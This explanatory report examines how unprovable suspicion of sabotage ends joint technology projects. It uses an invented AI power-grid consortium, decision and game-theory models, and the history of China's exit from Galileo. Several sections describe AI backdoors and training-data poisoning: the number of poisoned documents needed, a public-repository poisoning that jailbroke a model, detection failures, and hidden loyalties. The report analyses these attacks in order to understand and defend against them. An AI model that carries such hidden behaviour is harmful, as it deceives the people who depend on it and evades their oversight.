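# How unprovable suspicion of sabotage breaks joint technology projects

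## What partners fear, and why innocence is hard to prove

Suppose three states, A, B and C, jointly fund and train an AI model that writes and checks software for their power grids. The model approves a change to C's control code that leaves a login open to outsiders. C's engineers notice, close the hole and give the model the same change to check again. This time it rejects the change. They try several thousand variations, and the mistake never recurs. B supplied the last large batch of training data, and B and C are on bad terms over a pipeline, so C accuses B of planting the behaviour. B is innocent and denies it, but has no way to prove it. B can hand over its data, but C can answer that a competent saboteur would also hand over data that looked clean.

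The example is invented, but states have had similar quarrels over satellites, telephone networks, fighter aircraft and a space station. A consortium is a project that several states or organisations fund, build and govern together. An unprovable suspicion is one that no test available to the parties can confirm or dispel. When one arises inside a consortium, the other members must decide whether to keep working with the suspect without ever learning whether it is guilty. They can lose a project they all wanted even if no sabotage took place.

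### Tampering, spying and being cut off

C's complaint is about tampering, meaning a secret change to a shared product that helps one member against the others. Members also fear spying, where a partner uses the project to get access to their designs, data or networks. And they fear that a partner who controls a necessary part, licence or server will withdraw it, or switch the product off, when they need it most.

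Information security has long used the terms integrity, confidentiality and availability for what is at risk in each case. In *AI Integrity*, a policy paper on the sabotage of AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) apply these terms to AI. A hidden change to a model breaks its integrity, the theft of a model breaks confidentiality, and an attack that takes a data centre offline breaks availability. They think availability needs the least help, since outages cost companies money, and that integrity gets too little attention. That ranking suits a commercial supplier, but it is less reassuring to a state that worries a partner's government will one day order the supplier to stop.

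People treat these fears as one because the same partner usually inspires all of them. But evidence for one is weak evidence for another. A member who catches a partner copying files learns something about the partner's character but very little about whether the shared product works as it should. The remedies also conflict. Letting every member inspect the whole product makes tampering harder but copying easier. If every member country holds a working copy, no one can cut the others off, but the product can be stolen from more places.

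### Why a suspect may be unable to clear itself

A clean inspection result barely helps the suspect if the inspection would miss most sabotage. The Chinese company Huawei faced this problem in Britain, where a dedicated centre examined its telecoms equipment for years without being able to rule out a hidden flaw.

In other disputes, the evidence is destroyed or secret. Astronauts found a hole in the Soyuz MS-09 spacecraft in 2018, but the section containing it later burned up in the atmosphere, destroying the best evidence. In cases involving secrecy, an accuser may refuse to reveal the intelligence source it relies on, so the suspect cannot answer the charge, or the records that would clear the suspect may be its own state secrets.

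Even a perfect inspection would not settle a fear about a future act. Foreign buyers of the American F-35 fighter have worried that Washington could one day ground their jets. An engineer can take an aircraft apart and learn what is in it today, but cannot find out what the next software update will contain or what a government will order in ten years.

In the invented case, B faces all of these problems at once. C's tests are weak, B's records of where its data came from may involve its intelligence services, and even if C cleared the last batch, it could still worry about the next one.

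### How an AI model can hide a behaviour

Programmers write ordinary software as code that an inspector can read, but an AI model is produced by training. A computer runs the model on enormous quantities of text, images or other examples, and after each batch it adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, to bring the model's outputs a little closer to the ones wanted. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. No person chose any of them, and an inspector cannot tell from reading them what the model will do. During training, developers save copies of the weights from time to time, called checkpoints, so that they can restart after a fault or compare the model with an earlier version.

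A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a product that appears only under conditions chosen by whoever planted it. In an AI model, the condition might be a phrase, a marking on a vehicle, or signs that a piece of code belongs to a certain government. The model behaves normally at all other times, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor.

The usual way to sabotage a model is through its training data. Developers first train a model on a vast dataset, much of it public, and then refine it on smaller datasets that are mostly private. Banerjee and Aarne point out that anyone can try to poison the public data, while poisoning the private data generally takes an insider. A consortium increases the risk because every member that supplies data or staff is an insider.

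A small amount of poisoned training text can put a backdoor in a model. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by researchers at the AI company Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to do this in models of 600 million to 13 billion weights. At about 1,150 tokens per document (a token is a word or part of one), that is about 287,000 tokens. If a filter catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned text, an attacker must supply a thousand times as much, or about 287 million tokens. That is 0.00029 per cent of the 100 trillion tokens that might go into a very large model. This calculation assumes that 250 documents would still suffice for a model hundreds of times larger than any in the experiment, which the researchers did not test. It also assumes that the filter never discards good text, though real filters do.

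For an accused partner, it matters more that an outsider could have poisoned the data. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, placed text in public code repositories. The text ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and gave users a way around its safety rules. So even if C found poisoned documents in B's batch, B might have collected them from the public web in good faith.

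### How well anyone can find a backdoor in 2026

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, spent several years on the detection problem through a programme called TrojAI that began work in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, uses "trojan" for what this report calls a backdoor. Evaluation teams prepared sets of models with planted backdoors and kept the test sets hidden from the competitors. Teams from universities and companies submitted detectors, and the US standards institute NIST ran a public leaderboard. A detector had to judge a finished model without relying on control over its training, because most organisations have no such control over the models they acquire. A second phase, from 2022, added more kinds of model and the task of removing a backdoor once it was found.

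Two methods came out of the competition. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is quick, and it works best on small models when the analyst has comparable models for reference. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion searches for the input that would set off the backdoor. It needs far more computation, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the more successful method, especially as the models grew. With either method, a detector that worked on image recognition often failed on language, and the teams had to redo much of the work for each new domain.

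The report is most pessimistic about large language models, which underlie today's chatbots and coding agents and are what a consortium would most likely build. These models have too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the direction of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues call the traditional detection methods obsolete for such models. Defenders can weaken a backdoor, but they cannot be certain that the model is then free of backdoors.

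The programme also found natural trojans, the report's term for false shortcuts that a model learns without anyone planting them. A model that has seen cows mostly in green fields, for example, may come to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut in much the same way as a planted trigger. An alarm from a detector therefore does not establish that anyone tampered with the model, and C's open login may have been a fault of this kind. TrojAI's organisers could mark the detectors right or wrong because they knew which models they had altered, but C has no such list to check against. The detectors also did not attempt attribution, which means identifying who tampered with a model.

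Some kinds of interference are easier to catch. Banerjee and Aarne explain that if someone deletes weights or adds random noise to them, the damage shows up when the model is compared with saved checkpoints. If someone swaps the whole model for a poisoned one, a checksum, which is a short code computed from a file that changes if the file is altered, can reveal the swap. C can use a checksum to confirm that the model running on its grid is the one that left the joint data centre, but not that the training was honest, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed version to compare them with. Repeating the training does not settle the matter either, since two runs on the same data normally give different results.

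That leaves the data and the finished model. Banerjee and Aarne judge that tests that only put questions to a model are unlikely to uncover a backdoor. Tests that examine its internal workings often find backdoors that questioning misses, but an attacker can design against those tests too. Searching the data can also miss an attack. In one experiment they describe, known as Phantom Transfer, an AI judge was given an exact description of the attack and the behaviour it produced, and still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. In another, a model acquired a backdoor although neither the trigger nor the resulting behaviour appeared anywhere in its training data. Researchers built these attacks to show that they were possible, so they are not evidence that any state has used them. But they take away B's most natural defence, which is to open its archive to C. Even if C searches all of it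 and finds nothing, both will know that the search could have missed a real attack.

Theory offers no rescue, since it allows for backdoors that no efficient test can find.

### Joint AI projects, planned and proposed

As of early December 2026, no consortium of states appears to be training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), but one group has announced that it will. On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, with the European Commission, launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a research laboratory that pools public computing capacity with private investment. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports private pledges of €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial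 funding at more than €1 billion and reports that work is due to start in the second quarter of 2027.

Partners join these projects largely because they fear outsiders will cut them off. At the same Paris summit, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but several together can keep some freedom of choice. A member that leaves over a suspicion also gives up that advantage.

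Older proposals often use CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as their model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI (2025)*, which proposes a US-led partnership of allied states and companies, cites a 2024 news report that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had signalled support for a €100 billion "CERN for AI". But CERN is a weak guide to trust among members, because its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results available. Its members therefore have little to steal from one another, whereas the weights of a frontier model are worth stealing and have military uses.

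In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the research organisation Forethought prefers a different precedent: Intelsat, the body that the United States, European states, Canada, Japan and Australia formed in 1964 to run a global satellite network. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that performs as well as the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant thinking work.) Intelsat gave its members votes according to their use of the system. The United States began with 60.1 per cent, but important decisions needed a further 12.5 per cent from the others, and every member had free access to the inventions and technical data. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they realised they lacked the technology and bargained for the best terms they could get. Later agreements, in force from 1973, capped the American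 vote at 40 per cent. Forethought concedes that AGI has higher stakes and greater military uses.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the precedent into a draft treaty, with a warning that many of the specifics are probably wrong. The plan has nine founding members and guards against the risk that the strongest, the United States, seizes the data centres once AGI exists. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could unlock them. The kill switches would reduce the fear of an American takeover but raise another fear, because any founder could use them to shut the project down.

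Under the draft treaty's voting rules, enforcement would take two-thirds of the votes. The United States would hold at least 52 per cent, so the others could not enforce the treaty against it without its consent. The draft also suggests rules to keep the AI from being loyal to any single country. Banerjee and Aarne regard such a secret loyalty as the most severe long-term threat because it is so hard to detect. They doubt that current models are capable enough to have a secret loyalty, but expect that later models may be.

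## How suspicion ends cooperation: a model with numbers

C cannot find out whether B planted the open login, but it must still decide whether to stay in the project. A simple calculation shows how a sensible government can decide to leave even when its partner is innocent. The figures are invented for illustration, and the units could be billions of euros or any other measure of what C cares about.

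### When leaving is the better bet

Suppose C gains 10 from the project if the shared model is clean and loses 200 if B has tampered with it. The loss is larger because the model writes code for C's power grid, where a backdoor could cause blackouts. If C leaves and builds a weaker model alone, it gains 2. This payoff from leaving is called C's outside option. For now, assume only B could have tampered with the model.

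Write G for the gain, L for the loss, O for the outside option and p for the probability that C gives to tampering. On average, staying is worth

(1 − p) × G − p × L

and leaving is worth O. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the exit threshold, the probability of tampering above which a member does better to leave:

(G − O) / (G + L) = (10 − 2) / (10 + 200) = 3.8 per cent

At a 5 per cent probability of tampering, staying is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 200 = −0.5, so C leaves and takes its 2. C need not be paranoid or dislike B to make this choice. It believes B is 95 per cent likely to be innocent, but leaves because the loss from a tampered model would be twenty times the gain from a clean one.

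The threshold falls as the potential loss grows. C would tolerate a 7.3 per cent probability of tampering if the loss were 100, but only 2 per cent if it were 400. A good alternative also lowers the threshold. If C alone could build a model worth 9, it would leave once the probability of tampering passed 0.5 per cent.

One exit can also cause another. Suppose A, the third member, puts the probability of tampering at 3 per cent and is willing to stay. If C then leaves, A has to cover part of C's share of the costs, and A's gain from a clean project drops from 10 to 6. A's exit threshold falls to (6 − 2) / (6 + 200), or 1.9 per cent, so A leaves too, although it has learned nothing new about B.

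### What a passed audit is worth

B could offer to let C audit the model. The quality of an audit is described by its detection rate, the share of tampered products it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of clean products it flags. C's prior, the probability it gives to B's guilt before seeing the result, is 5 per cent here. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the two rates to give the posterior, the probability of B's guilt after the result.

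Suppose there are 1,000 projects like this one, of which 50 have been tampered with and 950 are clean. An audit with a 90 per cent detection rate and a 10 per cent false-alarm rate passes 5 of the tampered projects and 855 of the clean ones. C knows only that its project is one of the 860 that passed, so it puts the chance of tampering at 5 in 860, or 0.6 per cent, and stays in the project.

If the audit detects only 20 per cent of tampering, it passes 40 tampered projects along with the same 855 clean ones.

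| Audit result | Tampered projects (of 50) | Clean projects (of 950) | Posterior | C's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, 90% detection | 5 | 855 | 0.6% | Stays |
| Fails, 90% detection | 45 | 95 | 32% | Leaves |
| Passes, 20% detection | 40 | 855 | 4.5% | Leaves |
| Fails, 20% detection | 10 | 95 | 9.5% | Leaves |

With the weaker audit, an innocent B can agree to the inspection, pass it and still lose its partner. C leaves whatever the result, so the audit is a waste of money. A pass brings C back under its threshold only if the detection rate is at least 32 per cent, assuming the false-alarm rate stays at 10 per cent.

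The stronger audit is much better, but it still ends one in ten clean projects. About two-thirds of the projects that fail it are clean, because clean projects far outnumbered sabotaged ones at the start.

Repeating a weak audit may add almost nothing after the first pass, because a saboteur who built a backdoor to get past a certain test will get past it every time. If each repetition were an independent attempt, three passes in a row would bring the probability down to 3.6 per cent, just low enough, but a clean model would have a 27 per cent chance of failing at least one of the three audits. Given TrojAI's results on large language models, C's real audit would probably be closer to the weak one, at least against a skilled opponent.

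### What one accusation does

A has not seen the evidence from C's engineers, so it has to judge B partly by whether C accuses B. In this example, A has the same stakes and the same 5 per cent prior as C, and members accuse 60 per cent of guilty partners and 30 per cent of innocent ones. Innocent partners are sometimes accused because models can have faults that nobody caused deliberately, and because governments quarrel.

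Of the 1,000 imagined projects, accusations arise in 30 tampered ones and 285 clean ones. An accusation therefore raises A's estimate from 5 per cent to 30 out of 315, or 9.5 per cent. The accusation is weak evidence, since about nine out of ten accused partners are innocent, but the new estimate is far above the exit threshold.

The accusation made A leave, even though A's estimate was already above the threshold at 5 per cent. If C had accused no one, A would have known from that silence that its project was one of the other 685, of which 20 are tampered with. Its estimate would have fallen to 2.9 per cent, below the threshold, and A would have stayed.

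The same accusation does much less damage to a project that has already passed a good audit. If A's estimate were 0.6 per cent after the stronger audit, C's accusation would raise it to 1.2 per cent and A would stay.

How much an accusation should change A's estimate depends on how reliably C distinguishes guilty partners from innocent ones. If C accuses both equally often, A should ignore it. A penalty for false accusations might make C's accusations more informative by making C more careful. A also has to know where each accusation comes from. Two governments that reached the same suspicion separately would raise A's estimate from 5 to 17 per cent. If the second was only repeating what the first had told it, the estimate should stay at the 9.5 per cent reached after the first accusation. But governments that guard their intelligence sources may not let A find out whether the accusations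 were independent.

B will deny the charge whether or not it is guilty, so the denial doesn't change A's estimate. To change it, B would need a costly signal, an act that would be worthwhile for a trustworthy party but not for an untrustworthy one.

### Punishment when nobody has cheated

Partners in a long project deal with one another repeatedly, and the prospect of losing future cooperation gives each a reason to behave. Game theorists call this a repeated game. The best-known result on repeated games with unreliable evidence comes from Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), a study of how a price-fixing cartel can police itself when demand is uncertain.

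The firms in a cartel agree to produce less so that the price stays high, but each could profit by secretly producing more. Firms can't see what the others produce, only the market price, which falls when a firm cheats but also when customers buy less. Green and Porter assume that the industry is stable over time and that everything except each firm's own output is public. They also assume that firms choose only how much to produce, so the others can't punish a suspect alone.

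The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, whatever the reason, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then go back to the cartel's quotas. A firm considering cheating must weigh the extra profit now against a higher chance of a price war. With the right trigger and a long enough price war, cheating does not pay.

In this equilibrium no firm cheats, but a price war still starts whenever demand falls far enough. The firms know that weak demand is to blame, but they carry out the punishment because cheating would become safe if they once let a low price pass. Green and Porter give a hypothetical example with weekly prices, in which a normal week has a 2.5 per cent chance of triggering a price war that lasts ten weeks. The firms therefore have about one price war a year and spend a fifth of their time in one. These figures are close to Porter's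 estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

A consortium could copy this by agreeing to suspend data sharing for three months whenever an audit raises an alarm, without deciding who is at fault. The suspensions would sometimes hurt innocent members, but they would keep everyone honest. C's exit is different because C leaves over what it believes about B and has no date for coming back. The cartel's firms never come to think worse of one another, and they know in advance when their price war will end.

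The comparison with a cartel calls for caution, and Green and Porter themselves call the direct applicability of their model severely limited. A cartel can withstand ten bad weeks, but C may not be able to withstand a blackout. The cartel also has a signal that everyone can see, and *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) shows why that matters for organisations that agree to share security information.

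When all the organisations see the same imperfect signal, they can start and stop punishing together, and they still do better than they would in a single round. But C's evidence may be a secret intelligence report, and then A sees only that C has stopped cooperating.

A consortium might prefer to wait for strong statistical evidence before it punishes anyone. Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) analyze what this approach can achieve in *Test-then-Punish*. Their players agree on how often each of them will take each action, then observe one another and keep testing whether the observed actions fit the agreement. Once the evidence of a deviation is strong enough, they punish permanently.

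The test has two versions. One checks continuously and keeps the chance of ever punishing an innocent player below a limit chosen at the start, however long the game lasts, but it guards only against a player who deviates in the same way in every round. The other checks the record in blocks and can deal with any pattern of cheating, but it does not limit that chance over the whole game. Someone who plants a backdoor behaves well until the moment that matters, so a consortium would need the block version, and its innocent members would lose the guarantee. With one independent audit a year and a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, a clean project is more likely than not to have had a false alarm by the seventh year.

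What happens after a breakdown depends on whether the partners keep learning about each other. Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti (2013), in *War Signals*, modelled two ethnic groups that trade when they trust each other. In the model, war cuts off trade and leads the victims to think that the other group is unlikely to cooperate. Even an accidental war, such as one started by a belligerent minority, can lower trust so far that trade never recovers and wars recur. In their data on 174 countries from 1949 to 2008, a civil war in one five-year period was associated with a 36-percentage-point higher probability of civil war in the next, or 30 points after they controlled for factors such as income and democracy. They do not claim to have shown that distrust causes war, and a consortium is very different from a country in civil war. But C faces a similar trap, because after it leaves it will see no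 more of B's work and will have little chance of discovering that it was wrong.

Suspicion may not end cooperation permanently. Rohner and colleagues describe a model by Acemoglu and Wolitzky in which a conflict continues until hostile acts no longer provide any information about the side that commits them. One group then tries cooperating, and if the other is not inherently hostile, the conflict can end.

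### Blaming the likeliest suspect

So far B has been the only possible culprit. In a real consortium, A or an outsider could also have planted the backdoor, and C's suspicion of B affects what A or the outsider dares to do. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky studied this problem with cyberattacks in mind in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020).

The model has one defender and several possible attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike, and it alone knows how much it would gain. The defender then sees a signal that can miss an attack, report one that never happened, or point to the wrong attacker. The defender gains from punishing a guilty party but loses from punishing an innocent one, so it punishes a suspect only when it is sure enough. An attacker strikes if its gain outweighs the extra risk of punishment.

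When C has only two suspects, the more it suspects one, the less it suspects the other. Suppose C thinks B is four times as likely as A to tamper. (These numbers are again invented.) If C finds proof of tampering but no clue to who did it, and rules out everyone else, it will put the probability at 80 per cent for B and 20 per cent for A. If relations with B then get worse and C comes to think B nine times as likely, A's share falls to 10 per cent. A can now tamper at less risk, though it has done nothing to earn more trust. Baliga and colleagues find that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others attack more as well, because they are less likely to be blamed.

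The effect on B is just as bad. B has a reason to stay honest because honesty lowers its chance of being punished. If C will blame B for whatever goes wrong, honesty lowers that chance by less, so B has less to lose by sabotaging the project.

Some culprits go further and plant false clues. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In the model, the attackers most worth imitating are already aggressive and launch attacks that are easy to recognise. Their reputation can also protect them. In the early 2000s, hackers took Army helicopter specifications and Air Force flight-planning software from American military networks, in a breach later called Titan Rain. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* says the United States did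 not retaliate because the attacks were hard to attribute. Investigators had traced them to addresses in China, but Baliga and colleagues point out that China's reputation makes its computers a tempting cover for others, which lets Chinese hackers deny responsibility.

Better detection usually helps. In the model, fewer false alarms always strengthen deterrence, and so does catching more attacks, provided the defender gets no worse at identifying the attacker. If it does get worse, deterrence can collapse. In one of the paper's invented examples, Iran is the defender and punishes only when it is at least 75 per cent sure who attacked. Israel attacks at 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 per cent. Iran misses a third of the Israeli attacks, but when a signal points to Israel it can be 76 per cent sure, and a signal that points to Saudi Arabia is always right.

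Iran then gets better at detection and notices every Israeli attack, but the third it used to miss now look like Saudi attacks. Iran can no longer be sure enough to punish Saudi Arabia, so Saudi Arabia attacks whenever it can. More of the signals that point to Israel now come from Saudi attacks, so Iran becomes less sure about those signals too. In the end Iran punishes neither country, and both attack at every opportunity.

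A backdoor detector that finds tampering but misidentifies the culprit could have the same effect on a consortium. However, the defender in the model can use a detection only to punish, while C can also stop running the tampered model, which is a large benefit. A detector may therefore still be well worth having for C even if it cannot reliably identify the culprit.

Even a clue that is never wrong can lead to more attacks. In another example, the defender learns to recognise a piece of code that only one attacker uses, and finds it in a quarter of that attacker's strikes. When the code is missing, the defender now suspects a false alarm and punishes less often, so the attacker strikes at 33 per cent of its opportunities instead of 25 per cent. The defender can do better by committing in advance to a policy, which may mean punishing more after strong evidence and less after weak evidence.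 This matters for where a consortium should set its threshold for sanctions.

Baliga and colleagues assume that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is, and that attackers and defenders are separate parties, but every member of a consortium is both. If C wrongly punishes B, B may retaliate against C or blame A. The paper leaves open whether such mistakes would spread a conflict or contain it.

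### Where the numbers could mislead

The 5 per cent prior is the least reliable figure in the exit calculation. C has no long record of similar consortia to show how often partners tamper, so it bases its prior on its history with B and the views of whoever is in office. Two members can therefore see the same evidence, reason correctly and still reach different decisions. After the accusation described earlier, a member that began at 1 per cent would be at 2 per cent and stay, while one that began at 5 per cent would leave. A pass on a strong audit would settle their disagreement for practical purposes by lowering their estimates to 0.1 and 0.6 per cent. A weak audit would barely change either estimate.

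C's prior should also change when B knows that an audit is coming. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, solved a game in which two rival powers agree to pause AI development and each can secretly break the pause. In Gan's baseline, a country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats and is not caught in time, and 1.0 if the other side catches it and the race resumes. A 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to make cheating no better than complying. By the same logic, even a mediocre audit might deter B from tampering, and C could then reasonably start from a lower prior.

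This works only if B has something to lose and values it in the way C assumes. At that level of monitoring, a country that cheated would still succeed 68 per cent of the time, which is too often to reassure a partner whose grid is at risk. Gan also assumes that every report of cheating is true, and says that false findings could make agreement harder. In a consortium, false findings are as serious a problem as undetected cheating.

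Nobody knows the size of the loss either, though that alone need not change C's choice. If C thinks the loss is equally likely to be 50 or 350, the average is still 200 and the exit threshold is still 3.8 per cent. But a cautious government may plan for the worse figure, which lowers its threshold to 2.2 per cent. B's position is harder because it has to guess how large a loss C fears. If C puts the loss at 400, an audit needs a detection rate of 66 per cent, about twice as high as before, for a pass to keep C in the project. B could pay for an audit that it thinks is good enough, and C could still leave after a pass.

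The most hopeful objection is that going alone may be worth less than the model assumes. C leaves so readily because going alone is worth 2. If it were worth 0, the threshold would rise to 4.8 per cent, and even the weak audit would keep C in. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies similar reasoning to agreements to hold back artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It argues that a race would be so dangerous for everyone that even verification far from perfect could make cooperation possible. The argument is sound if the governments share that view of the race. A government that expects to win will value going alone more and will need much better verification.

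Years of working together can lower the outside option too, as members give up their own laboratories and come to rely on one another's chips, data and staff. C's outside option would have to fall from 2 to −10 for one accusation to leave it undecided between staying and leaving. But relying on a partner usually means relying on the shared product as well. If C also runs more of its grid on the model, and the loss from tampering doubles to 400, the threshold drops from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent and the accusation is once again enough to drive C out. Dependence holds a project together best when members would find it hard to replace their partners but could switch off the shared product for a while without disaster.

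## Galileo and BeiDou: China joins and leaves Europe's satellite project

When China joined Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation project, in 2003, it had less to lose than most partners because it already had a small navigation system of its own in orbit. Within four years it no longer had any say in Galileo's decisions. China and Europe then built separate global systems and argued for years over whether China's military signal could share frequencies with Europe's. China's partners had worried about what it would do with the signals and the know-how, which no inspection could have revealed, though no one accused it of sabotaging Galileo.

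A navigation satellite carries an atomic clock and broadcasts the time. A receiver works out its distance from each satellite by how long the signal took to arrive, and with four satellites it can find its position. The clocks have to be extremely accurate, because an error of a billionth of a second changes the measured distance by 30 centimetres. In the 1990s Europe relied on the American Global Positioning System (GPS). *E.U.-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System* (Matias, 2007) traces Europe's wish for independence partly to the Kosovo war, when European forces depended entirely on GPS.

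### What China signed and paid

The two sides signed their agreement at a summit in Beijing on 30 October 2003. China pledged €200 million, about 6 per cent of what Galileo was then expected to cost. The Council of the European Union's *Cooperation Agreement on a Civil Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS)* (2003) covers research, manufacturing, training, radio frequencies and security. Under article 4, however, China would need a separate agreement before it could work on Galileo's encrypted government signal, security features or critical controls, or receive classified information.

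Article 4 also left Europe free to replace the Galileo Joint Undertaking, the body that then ran the project. China was about to join that body, but the agreement gave China no right to a seat in any successor.

The parties promised to protect satellite navigation from misuse and hostile acts and to set up a channel for consultation on security, but they left the details to their security authorities. They would settle disputes by "friendly consultations", although either could still take a trade complaint to the World Trade Organization. The agreement provided no arbitrator and no procedure for examining a suspicion. It ran for five years at a time, and either side could end it with three months' notice. China might need European permission to export sensitive Galileo items to other countries. Inside China, Europe's export controls and the usual intellectual property protections were the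 main limits on what Chinese engineers did with their new knowledge.

China's National Remote Sensing Center joined the Joint Undertaking in October 2004. Of the money China pledged, €70 million was for developing the system and the rest was for deploying it, according to a Joint Undertaking press release that Times Higher Education reprinted as *China and Europe* (2005). The deployment money was to go through whichever private company won the contract to run Galileo. By June 2005, three Chinese experts were working in the Brussels office, and seven contracts with Chinese organisations were due within weeks.

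Very little of this money reached Europe. The trade newspaper SpaceNews reported in June 2006 that China would spend almost all of the €200 million at home, on ground installations and building up its own navigation industry. China had deposited €5 million with the Joint Undertaking for its shareholding. Chinese suppliers were also to provide the search-and-rescue equipment for Galileo's first four test satellites.

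### The signal reserved for Europe's governments

Anyone with a receiver, including a foreign army, can use Galileo's ordinary signals. The Public Regulated Service (PRS) is a separate encrypted signal for authorised government users such as police forces, emergency services and peacekeepers. In 2009 SpaceNews described the military as the largest future market for PRS.

The encryption matters most in a war. An army can jam the open navigation signals over a battlefield so that its enemy cannot use them to find its position, and keep using its own encrypted signal on a different frequency. If Chinese forces had PRS receivers, Europe could not jam the signal they were using without losing it too.

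Casarini (2006), in *A critical analysis of European Union Foreign Policy towards China*, calls access to the encrypted signals the central political question of the partnership. Other countries that wanted to cooperate, such as India, Brazil and Israel, would get only unencrypted signals. Europe had not officially refused China access to the encrypted ones, but European officials promised a "security firewall" to keep it away from secret Western traffic. Officials in Brussels and the larger member states told Casarini that China's final role would depend on how political relations developed, so China had bought its share before Europe decided what the share would include.

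The arms embargo that Europe had imposed after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 was a further obstacle, because it covered some of the equipment China needed to read the encrypted signal. From the end of 2003 France, and to a lesser extent Germany, proposed lifting the embargo. They argued that it made little sense against a country that Europe trusted enough to bring into its main space project.

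### What China's partners suspected

American officials feared above all that China's army would use Galileo in a war over Taiwan. European officials replied that the PRS was encrypted and that China would not have access to it. Matias reports that this did not convince the Americans.

The United States and Japan also feared that joint work would give China technology for its weapons and its own satellites. Matias thought this would be almost impossible to prevent. China did little to hide this aim. In a 2004 interview with Casarini, its foreign ministry gave the official view that Galileo would help China's "independent research on its own satellite-navigation systems". European companies wanted access to the Chinese market and expected Chinese companies to gain know-how in return.

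The Galileo case is relevant to fears about a partner's future conduct, like those of the F-35's foreign buyers. It offers no evidence on how a consortium handles an accusation of tampering, because Europe, unlike C in the invented power-grid project, had no fault to explain or breach to investigate. Europe also could not distinguish what an engineer had learned on a Galileo contract from what the same engineer would have worked out in Beijing.

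### How China lost its seat

The European Union had passed the law creating the Joint Undertaking's successor, the Galileo Supervisory Authority, in July 2004, three months before China took its seat in the Joint Undertaking. A year later, China's place in the new body was still under negotiation. EU transport ministers discussed it in June 2006, and an official familiar with the meeting told SpaceNews that they were close to agreeing to keep China out. Another official said, "We cannot let them join the Supervisory Authority." The new body would own Galileo and help to oversee the PRS, which no government outside Europe was to use. China's shareholding would lapse when the Joint Undertaking closed at the end of the year, and officials expected to refund China's deposit, less expenses.

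Private companies were supposed to pay for much of Galileo and recover the money from its users, but in 2007 the EU gave up negotiating with them and decided to pay for the system itself, as the European Commission's *Mid-term review of the European satellite radio navigation programmes* (2011) recounts. This meant there would be no private operator, through which China had planned to put its remaining €130 million into Galileo.

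Inside GNSS's *Brussels View* attributes China's exclusion from major decisions to both security concerns and the financial collapse. The order of events suggests that the two had different effects. In 2006, while the talks with the private companies were still going on, China was already on course to lose its seat, and the officials involved pointed to the secure signal. The financial collapse can't explain the loss of the seat, but it helps explain why China got no commercial role in its place.

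But Israel, which had also paid €5 million for a share, lost its holding at the same time under the same security rule, so the rule alone does not show suspicion of China. China would have needed an exception even if everyone had trusted it. Suspicion probably mattered because it made an exception unthinkable, especially after Chinese officials disclosed plans that spring for a global system of their own.

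The case that American pressure was the direct cause is weaker. Washington had objected to China's participation from 2003, but Europe signed the agreement and gave China a seat anyway. SpaceNews' reports of June 2006 do not connect the ministers' position to any American demand. The pressure seems to have worked earlier and less directly. Casarini concluded from a Commission interview in late 2005 that Europe's most pressing political problem over China was to assure the Americans that the necessary barriers were in place. That gave Europe a strong reason to keep China out of the PRS, and once the new body had charge of the PRS, this meant keeping China off the body's board as well.

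### Two accounts of who was wronged

Gongling Sun, who represented a Chinese state space company in Europe, gave China's side at a round table in Brussels some years later. "We were invited, and then we were uninvited," Sun said, according to Inside GNSS. The Space Review's *Galileo and the Chinese*, an American commentary, describes China as feeling badly used and partly humiliated because it had paid to become a partner and was then shut out of the controlling bodies. China's grievance over this exclusion is easy to understand, but its complaint about money is weaker, since it was spending most of its contribution on its own industry.

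Dinerman gave the opposing account in *Galileo gets a Chinese overlay* (2006), arguing that China had wanted above all to learn how to build a modern navigation system and had no good reason to accept a minor role once Europe ruled out full membership. Dinerman pointed to a Chinese order for atomic clocks from a Swiss company, and took them to be hydrogen masers, the most accurate kind on Galileo's satellites.

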